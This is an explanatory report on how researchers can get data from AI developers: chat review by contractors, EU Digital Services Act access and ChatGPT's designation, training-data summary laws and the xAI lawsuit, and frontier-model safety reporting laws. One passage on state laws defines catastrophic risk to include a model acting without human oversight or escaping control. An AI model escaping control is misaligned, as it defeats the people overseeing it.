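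OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove personal information before contractors review chats, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. That makes it easier to work out whom a chat is about. Users can turn off the setting that allows OpenAI to train on their chats, but *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that this does not withdraw earlier chats that were already eligible.

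Like OpenAI, several other companies already let people read users' chats when this helps to improve a product. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see certain personal information. Human review is a separate process from OpenAI's usage study and from Clio, so it doesn't contradict the claims that nobody read the messages in that study or that Clio shows analysts no raw conversations.

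Contractors differ from academics in that the company directs their work and can dismiss anyone who breaks its rules, while academics want to publish what they find. The fact that contractors already intrude on users' privacy also doesn't justify letting academics do so. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said the same of email. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing what they type.

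These are good reasons to tell users plainly who may read their chats and to let them refuse, but weaker reasons to exclude researchers altogether. A few vetted readers checking a few hundred conversations in a secure room, without the memory summaries, would expose far fewer users than Project Lily does.

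## The EU Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

Outside researchers have seen chatbot companies' own records only with the companies' consent. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to such records even if the company objects. This route covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore cannot yet use this route to get data from OpenAI.

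### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, gives researchers two separate rights. One, in Article 40(4), covers non-public data, which for a chatbot would include usage logs and internal test results. Researchers must first convince a national regulator, which then sends the company a formal demand called a reasoned request.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the company's site or app. Researchers apply to the company directly, and they may work for a nonprofit that does not count as a research organisation. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it.

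The right to access public data is useful on social media, where millions of posts are open to everyone, but it may offer little on ChatGPT, where most conversations are visible only to the user. A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers are public because anyone can ask the questions, and that OpenAI must therefore let researchers send thousands of questions automatically. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed. Companies and researchers still disagree about what counts as public on older platforms, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026).

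Both rights are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these as illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. Under Article 40(4), researchers can also study whether a company's measures against these risks work. The list is broad enough for most research on harm, but studies of whether ChatGPT makes programmers more productive, or whether a model saw a test's questions during training, would be hard to fit into it.

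### Who can become a vetted researcher

Approval as a vetted researcher covers only one project and one company's data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they can keep the data secure, that they need the data and time period they request, and that the project concerns systemic risks or measures against them. They must commit to publishing the results free of charge.

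Applicants do not have to work at a university. According to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, a civil society group may qualify if it conducts scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. Journalists and company researchers can apply but must be affiliated with a research organisation. Researchers outside the EU can also qualify, according to Bruns, although sending them personal data requires extra legal safeguards.

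The condition on commercial interests could be awkward for people who study AI. The Irish regulator says that applicants must show they are independent, and that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. The rules cover only interests relevant to the project, but it is unclear whether accepting a developer's free credits would count against an applicant.

An approved team also can't reuse the data for a second project, and must submit a new application to add a member. Coimisiún na Meán forbids vetted researchers to share the data with peer reviewers, so a journal would have to judge a paper without seeing its data.

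### From application to data

In July 2025, the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a delegated act that sets out the detailed procedure for applying Article 40(4). It took effect on 29 October 2025. The act requires each company to publish a catalogue of data that researchers might request, with suggested conditions for access. Researchers may also request data that the catalogue leaves out. Weller described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial, so researchers will probably need to make such requests.

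Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own institution's country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The regulator in the company's country always makes the decision. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on requests for ChatGPT data. It must issue a reasoned request or explain its refusal within 80 working days, though it can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.

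The reasoned request states when access begins and ends and what form it takes. The regulator may tell the company to send the data to the researchers, or to let them analyse it in a secure environment. The company must also supply the codebooks and change logs that researchers need to understand the data. It can't ban standard analysis software or impose its own deletion rules unless the request allows this.

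The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative that would still serve the research. The regulator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already prevent it.

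The delegated act treats commercial concerns as a reason to change how a company provides data, not as an automatic reason to refuse access. For example, if OpenAI feared that a competitor would use ChatGPT's answers for distillation, that would be a good reason to provide the data in a secure environment but a poor reason to withhold it.

A company that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline to take part. The company can also go to court. The law firm Matheson's guide to the Irish procedure, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, says a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within a tight deadline.

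| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days after it receives the request |
| Regulator rules on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days after the ruling |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, these steps would take about 33 weeks. That excludes public holidays, court cases and the time the company gets to prepare the data.

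### Requests, refusals and fines so far

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, tried to use Article 40(4) to get data about a chatbot before the access system was ready. Earlier research had found factual errors in a third of the answers that Microsoft's Bing Chat, now called Copilot, gave about three German and Swiss elections in 2023. Some answers had the wrong election date, and others included made-up scandals about candidates. AlgorithmWatch (2024) and a partner group, AI Forensics, wanted Microsoft's internal data to find out how large the problem was and whether the company's fixes worked.

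AlgorithmWatch submitted the request on 17 February 2024, the day the right was supposed to take effect and less than four months before the elections to the European Parliament. But the delegated act had still not been adopted, and researchers had to wait another 20 months for the system to start, until long after the elections.

In the week the system opened, AlgorithmWatch applied again, this time for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Only Google can count both groups across all its users. The nonprofit fears that news sites will lose the visitors who fund their reporting. In its own tests that September, several summaries named Olaf Scholz as Germany's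 chancellor months after he left office.

AlgorithmWatch has probably not received this data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported on 4 September that the group was already using its access as a vetted researcher. But Weller said twelve days later that regulators had not approved any application under Article 40(4), and AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request.

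*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the best account of a refused data request. The research team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research interface failed to supply, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

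The application failed five of the seven conditions, even though two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot on the procedure. The researchers had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They had also said too little about commercial independence, security, the need for the data, and how they would publish without exposing personal information. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of the failure, since they applied before the regulators had published guidance and treated the application like one for a research grant. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

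Other applicants have not done much better. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, though AI features were among the main topics. In Germany, applicants withdrew six of the eight applications received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Some of this is surely because the system is new. But most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has to handle most of the work, and ChatGPT will add to it.

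Companies have faced penalties only over public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for failing to give researchers such data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026). The investigation took two years. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* points out that the access X offered researchers matched a product anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

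The online shop AliExpress avoided a ruling on this point in June 2025 by making binding promises that covered researchers' access. The Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October. Some companies have also added their own conditions. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* reports that Google has accepted only researchers based in the EU, a limit that does not appear in the Act. The Commission also enforces access to non-public data, but it can hardly punish a company for ignoring a reasoned request until a regulator has issued one.

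### How ChatGPT came under the law

The Act has no category for chatbots. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a group that previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission had hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to its written answer to members of the European Parliament, quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*. By the time it made the designation on 31 August, the figure had reached 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI supplied this figure, and the Commission does not vouch for the method used to calculate it.

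The legal question was whether a service that writes answers can be a search engine. Under the Act, a search engine may return results "in any format", which helps the Commission's case. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026), a media law researcher in Hamburg, considers the decision defensible because ChatGPT gathers information from the web and many people use it to search. OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

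The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* sets the companies' deadline at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". This is the date to follow, although press reports differ. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) give the end of November, and PPC Land gives the end of December.

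The Commission seems to have changed its press release after publishing it. PPC Land describes a version that put Reddit under the Irish regulator, whereas the later reprint puts it under the Dutch one. An early version may also have contained the November date, which would explain the confusion.

ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026). Other standalone chatbots, such as Claude and Google's Gemini app, therefore remain outside this part of the law. Researchers may still be able to study AI features inside services that the Commission has already designated, such as AI Overviews in Google Search or the chatbot Grok on X, which the Commission has been investigating since January 2026. Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with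 similar search functions once they have enough users. Article 40 would give researchers no right to data from a chatbot that reaches fewer than 45 million people a month, even if it did serious harm.

### Does the right cover ordinary chat?

The 159.1 million people used ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations never involve a web search. When a student asks for help with an essay, or a lonely teenager talks to ChatGPT for hours, the model can answer entirely from what it learned in training. It is not yet clear whether researchers can request data on such conversations. The decision might clarify this, but the Commission had not published it when Mast wrote on 2 September.

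There are good arguments for limiting researchers' access to data from ChatGPT's search function. The Commission could designate ChatGPT only because it works as a search engine, and it based the designation on the number of search users. The Commission has also distinguished between parts of a service before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, and it based WhatsApp's designation in January 2026 on the number of people who use its public Channels. Mast adds that lawmakers wrote the Act with services that spread other people's content in mind, while chatbots also produce their own, so some of the Act's rules fit chatbots badly.

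Article 34 of the Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a related system. Vermeulen, who also co-wrote the 2024 Mozilla-backed proposal for researcher access, has argued since 2023 that the law should cover ChatGPT, so he is not neutral. But the Commission said in its announcement that it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system", which allows this broader reading but does not confirm it.

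The comparison with Snapchat is also imperfect because Snapchat separates private messages from public posts, while ChatGPT mixes search and chat in one conversation. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that users no longer have to choose a search mode because ChatGPT can search automatically. If researchers could see only the answers that involved a search, they might get the third reply in a conversation without the two before it. OpenAI could also reduce the data available to them by making ChatGPT search less often.

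Article 40(4) limits the purpose of the research but doesn't list the types of data researchers may request. Even on the narrow reading, a researcher could argue that judging the risks of ChatGPT's search answers requires comparing them with its other answers. The broader reading therefore seems better for research on harm, but OpenAI has a serious argument against it, and the courts may have to decide.

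A related question is how far researchers can examine the underlying model. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that an assessment of ChatGPT's risks should cover its training data, because that data affects how reliable its answers are. Mast suggests a division of labour in which the EU AI Act deals with risks from the model and the Digital Services Act deals with how people use the service built on it.

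### A request about self-harm advice to minors

Suppose psychologists and computer scientists at a Danish university want to know how often ChatGPT gives users under 18 dangerous advice about self-harm, and whether a recent change to its safeguards helped. The topic fits the law well, because the law's list of systemic risks includes threats to the protection of minors and to users' mental well-being. The team may also study the safeguards, because they are measures against those risks.

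Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires the team to first consider whether public data would be enough. The team could open test accounts and pose as teenagers, but only logs can show how often real teenagers get such advice, so it has a good reason to ask for them.

It might request these data:

- monthly counts of conversations that OpenAI's filters flagged for self-harm, by age group, country and model version, and by whether ChatGPT searched the web
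- the change log for the safeguard, and the results of any tests that OpenAI ran before introducing it
- the text of 2,000 flagged conversations with minors, half from before the change and half from after it
- 500 more conversations that the filters almost flagged, to look for missed cases

The delegated act supports the request for test results, because its examples of relevant data include tests of new features before their release. The team must justify the number of conversations it requests. If 10% of the flagged conversations contained dangerous advice before the change and 6% did so afterwards, samples of 1,000 each would measure the drop of four percentage points to within about 2.4 points at 95% confidence, which is precise enough to show that the advice improved. A million conversations would give more precision than the team needs, and the regulator would probably reject the request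 as disproportionate.

Privacy is the hardest part of the application. Children's conversations about self-harm contain health information, which EU law protects especially strictly, and a child may be identifiable even after OpenAI has removed the name. The team would need a legal basis for handling the data and should provide a written risk assessment. It would be sensible to offer to read the text only in a secure environment and to export only tables that a reviewer has checked.

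The team could then apply through the Danish regulator, which would forward the application to Dublin with a first opinion. The team should submit everything in English and attach proof of employment for each member, declarations of independence and a letter from the university about security. Even well-qualified applicants can be refused over missing paperwork, as the TikTok refusal shows.

If the Irish regulator agreed, OpenAI would have 15 days to object. It might say that it doesn't know which users are minors. If it only estimates ages, the regulator could ask for the estimates and their error rates instead. OpenAI might also argue that sharing conversations that slipped past its filters would teach people how to evade them. That is a security concern, but a secure environment and a promise not to publish the exact wording would reduce it considerably.

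OpenAI could instead offer to classify the conversations itself and hand over only totals. The regulator should be wary of this offer, because the classifier's errors are part of what the team wants to study. If OpenAI objected that ordinary chat falls outside the law, the objection would not easily fit either of the two permitted grounds. OpenAI would probably have to make that argument in court, which could delay the project far beyond the normal timetable.

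Without a court case, a team that applied in mid-January 2027 might have its data in June if OpenAI accepted the request promptly, or in September or later if OpenAI used every step the procedure allows. The team could then publish how often the advice was dangerous and whether the safeguard had made dangerous advice less frequent. It would need other evidence, such as interviews or hospital records, to find out whether children acted on the advice.

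## Published summaries of training data

Researchers may struggle to use the Digital Services Act to find out what data a model was trained on, because the act covers only research on systemic risks in the EU. Two other laws, one in the EU and one in California, require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary describes the sources of the data but does not include the data. A bill in the US Congress would add a federal requirement.

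### What the rules require

| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California's AB 2013 | Federal bill, H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including open-source ones | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, free or paid, released since 2022 | Companies that make the largest models |
| When the summary is due | By the time the model goes on the market; by August 2027 for models from before August 2025 | Before each release or substantial change | No deadline reported |
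| Level of detail | A six-page template | A "high-level summary" on 12 topics, in any format | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would decide |
| Trade secrets | Less detail on licensed and private data; broad size ranges | Size ranges allowed, but no exemption | Sponsors want to protect companies' methods |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under another law | None reported |
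| Status | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026; under challenge in court | A bill in the House as of April 2026 |

Both existing laws require the summary only when a model is released, so a company can generally use a new model in-house for months before it has to describe the training data.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers in the EU must fill in. They must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or video. If they scraped the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

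The template is much less demanding elsewhere. A developer has to say whether it licensed data from rightsholders, but not from whom. It has to name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known, and it can keep the exact mix of sources secret. It reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

AB 2013, now section 3111 of California's Civil Code, requires some of the same information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The original bill was stricter. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that legislators responded to industry objections by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and accepting ranges instead of exact numbers.

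The federal bill leaves the most undecided, and whether it would help researchers depends on rules the FTC has yet to write. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, the bill's lead sponsor, wants the public to have some insight into how companies train and test their models without making them give away "their secret sauce". Large companies have asked for one federal standard in place of many state laws.

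### Apertus and Phi-4 against the EU template

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries that follow the EU template. By January 2026 they had found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They divided the template into 242 items, gave each applicable item a full, half or zero mark, and weighted the important items more heavily. Apertus, the Swiss open model, scored highest and Phi-4 lowest. The table gives the transparency marks, which measure how clear, complete, consistent and correct each part was.

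| What the template asks for | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model, and the types and amount of data | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets, with the large ones named | 100% | 4% |
| Licensed and other private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Scraped websites, with crawlers, dates and top domains | 100% | 0% |
| Whether the company trained on its users' data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic data and other sources | 100% | 9% |
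| Respect for opt-outs and removal of illegal content | 100% | 52% |

The Swiss team filled in every field and marked those that did not apply. Microsoft left out the questions about user data. When asked whether it had trained on public data, it wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. However, Microsoft never called the document an AI Act summary, and Phi-4 is old enough that the company has until August 2027 to publish one.

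A developer can score highly while disclosing little, because a clear "no" to a question earns full marks for that part. Bria AI, which says it trains its image model only on licensed data, scored 87% for transparency, but the template has almost no questions about licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues had no access to training data, so they could judge whether an answer was clear and plausible but not whether it was true.

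### What the largest developers have published

Blankvoort and colleagues looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They may have missed one, since there is no central register, but Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still trying to understand the requirements. The researchers' paper *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) suggests that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it.

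That year is over, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But training data may not be its first priority. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that requests addressed issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use.

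Companies have been more willing to publish under California's looser rules. OpenAI posted a short statement that groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The statement would answer the EU template's yes-or-no questions about user and synthetic data, but the template also requires the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped domains. Google posted one brief statement for products ranging from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic in the law. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

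### xAI's lawsuit and the case for brief summaries

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has published a similarly broad statement in California, but it sued the state in December 2025 to block the law. It argues that the law is too vague, forces the company to speak, and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

In the lawsuit, xAI also makes the main commercial argument for keeping summaries short. Developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It adds that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also doubts that consumers would use the information, in which case competitors would benefit most.

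Companies also worry about lawsuits. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the federal bill seemed more likely to create lawsuits than transparency.

In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as also seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

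On appeal, California argues that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. One judge asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end.

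The strength of xAI's trade-secret claim seems to depend on how much detail California requires. The claim is weak if xAI only has to say that it used "public internet data", because a rival learns almost nothing from that. It would be much stronger if California required a list of specialist datasets with their sizes and dates. The EU template avoids part of this problem by letting companies withhold the names of their licensing partners and the mix of sources.

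In reply to complaints that summaries are a burden, Blankvoort and colleagues argue that small teams have published good ones, so rich companies can too. This is a convincing answer to concerns about the amount of work, but a weaker one to concerns about commercial cost, because these teams are open-source developers with fewer secrets to lose.

### Were one patient's records in the training data?

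Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws rest on three fallacies. Lawmakers assume that the required disclosures will serve the laws' stated goals, that companies will disclose accurately, and that accurate disclosures will change what companies do. They call the resulting problems the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap, respectively.

A person probably can't learn from a published summary whether a model was trained on her records. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include personal information, but the answer is probably yes for almost every model trained on the web, whether or not her records were included. The EU's list of domains could be more useful because it might include the site where her records appeared. But the developer might have skipped that page or filtered it out, and a small site would probably not be on the list.

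Researchers need a way to submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and say that no current policy requires it. The closest provision in the EU template is a non-binding recommendation that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped protected works from a domain that the summary doesn't list.

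Researchers who want to know whether a test leaked into the training data have the same problem. A test of 500 problems with 200 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens. If a developer used public text datasets totalling 1 trillion tokens, the EU template would require it to name only those larger than 30 billion tokens, which is 300,000 times the size of the test.

The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission says it will not check whether specific content was in the training data. This enforcement gap would matter if a developer said it had removed all medical records, because a patient couldn't disprove that just by questioning the model.

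California's AB 2013 gives no agency the job of enforcing it, though the state's attorney general can probably sue under unfair competition law. A researcher could sue only if she had lost money because of the failure to disclose. A company may also decide that a fine of $2,500 per violation is cheaper than the privacy or copyright claims that full disclosure could bring, although the total fine would depend on how a court counts violations.

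Even a court can find it hard to check a developer's account of its training data. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. His doubts don't prove that Meta left anything out, but the plaintiffs at least had lawyers and a right to demand evidence, which readers of a public summary don't have.

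Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, are a discouraging precedent. Shen and colleagues note that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators still stopped random checks. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content because inspectors can't buy a dataset to test it, as they can with food.

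The impact gap would remain even if the developer admitted that it had used her records. She could switch to another chatbot, but its developer has probably trained on much of the same web data. Methods for making a model "unlearn" information do not guarantee that it will never reappear. She would need a separate right, for example under privacy law, to force the original developer to act.

Companies can also respond to disclosure rules in ways that make the information less useful. After the US required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers ran little risk by over-reporting it. Google similarly runs little risk by stating that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material.

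AB 2013's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge whether to trust an AI system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. The three gaps are a serious problem for that aim, but less so if the summaries are intended for journalists, academics and nonprofits, as Shen and colleagues recommend. A linguist could use a good EU summary to see which languages the training data covers, and a publisher could search the list of domains for its own site.

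### Why developers rarely release the data

Publishing the data itself would let researchers answer many more questions, but few developers could do so lawfully, because training data contains books, articles and pictures that belong to other people. Even if courts decide that training on a book is fair use, that would not entitle a developer to distribute copies of it. A newspaper that licenses its archive for training is very unlikely to let the developer publish it.

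The data also contains personal details that people never expected to see collected in one place, and a company can't recall downloaded copies, as AOL found. Some scraped material is illegal to distribute. In the EU template, developers describe how they remove such content, especially child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, but filters miss some of it, and publishing the data would spread what remained.

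Size is a weaker excuse, at least for text. At about four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on two or three large hard drives. A million hours of video, at one gigabyte per hour, would need 25 times as much space.

For many companies, the commercial value of training data is probably the main obstacle to disclosure. Shen and colleagues point out that little is known about the data that made DeepSeek's R1 model so good at mathematics and programming. A rival with the full dataset could skip the work of finding and cleaning it. Openness might help new companies compete, which is good for the public but gives established developers no reason to disclose their data voluntarily.

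### Samples, search tools and secure rooms

Researchers can answer some questions without a full copy of the data. They could read a random sample of 10,000 documents to estimate how much of the dataset is in Polish or concerns health. But such a sample would be almost useless to the patient. If the developer had trained on her records and the dataset held 10 billion documents, the chance that her records were in the sample would be one in a million.

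A search tool would suit her better, because she could enter a passage from her records and learn whether it appears in the training data. However, an exact search would miss a translation or a copy with different punctuation, and a short phrase might match thousands of unrelated pages. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models reproduced a text although the training data contained none of its exact word sequences. A developer could therefore pass an exact-match test and still have used the content in another form.

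A public tool for searching training data could expose private information about people. For example, anyone could search for a sentence linking a named person to a disease and learn whether the data contains it. With enough searches, a competitor could also work out which sources the developer had used. Identity checks and a cap on the number of searches would reduce both risks.

Website owners can set up their own test of whether a model was trained on their pages. A patient forum could add a unique invented sentence, known as a canary, to its pages and later check whether a model assigns that sentence an unusually high probability. The forum needs only access to the model, but the test works only for data collected after the canary was added, and a developer's filters might remove the canary.

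For vetted researchers, the best option is probably a good search tool in a secure room. They could try different spellings and read matching passages in context, while the company kept the data. There is a precedent in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which a US court let authors inspect training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical skills might search only for exact phrases, so the researchers would need some expertise.

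They would also have to trust that the company had put all of its training data in the room. A developer could make this easier to check by publishing a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training, which would let researchers confirm later that nobody had altered it. Proving that the model learned only from that dataset is much harder, and Shen and colleagues list it as a problem computer scientists still have to solve.

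## Evaluation reports and incident notices required by law

Some laws require developers to describe how they tested a model for serious dangers and to report some of its failures to a government office. The EU has such rules for the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. Researchers can read the documents that developers must publish, but none of these laws gives them a right to the prompts, answers and logs behind those documents.

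The three state laws apply to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside all three laws.

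| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code; the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties behind it since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027; safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Owed to the public | Summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, by release | As in California | As in California, but machine-readable |
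| Owed to the regulator | Full model report, by release | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Developer must say how far they took part | As in California | Annual independent audit |

### The EU code and the Commission's powers

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

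A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report explains how the company tested for systemic risks and why it considers them acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples would be useful to researchers, but the company doesn't have to give them to anyone except the AI Office. The report's public summary can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards.

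The code also requires testing by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, signatories must give a number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards. This is probably the code's most useful provision for academics. It lets them run their own tests but doesn't give them the company's test records.

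The Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act itself. It can demand documents and information from a developer, and began doing so in August 2026. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this. An academic could be appointed, but would work on the Commission's questions and be bound by its confidentiality rules.

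### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new frontier model. They can include these summaries in a system card, the document that developers usually publish with a new model. The law does not specify which tests to run or how much detail a summary needs.

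A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. The law exempts these summaries and incident reports from public records requests, so researchers can't obtain them that way. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

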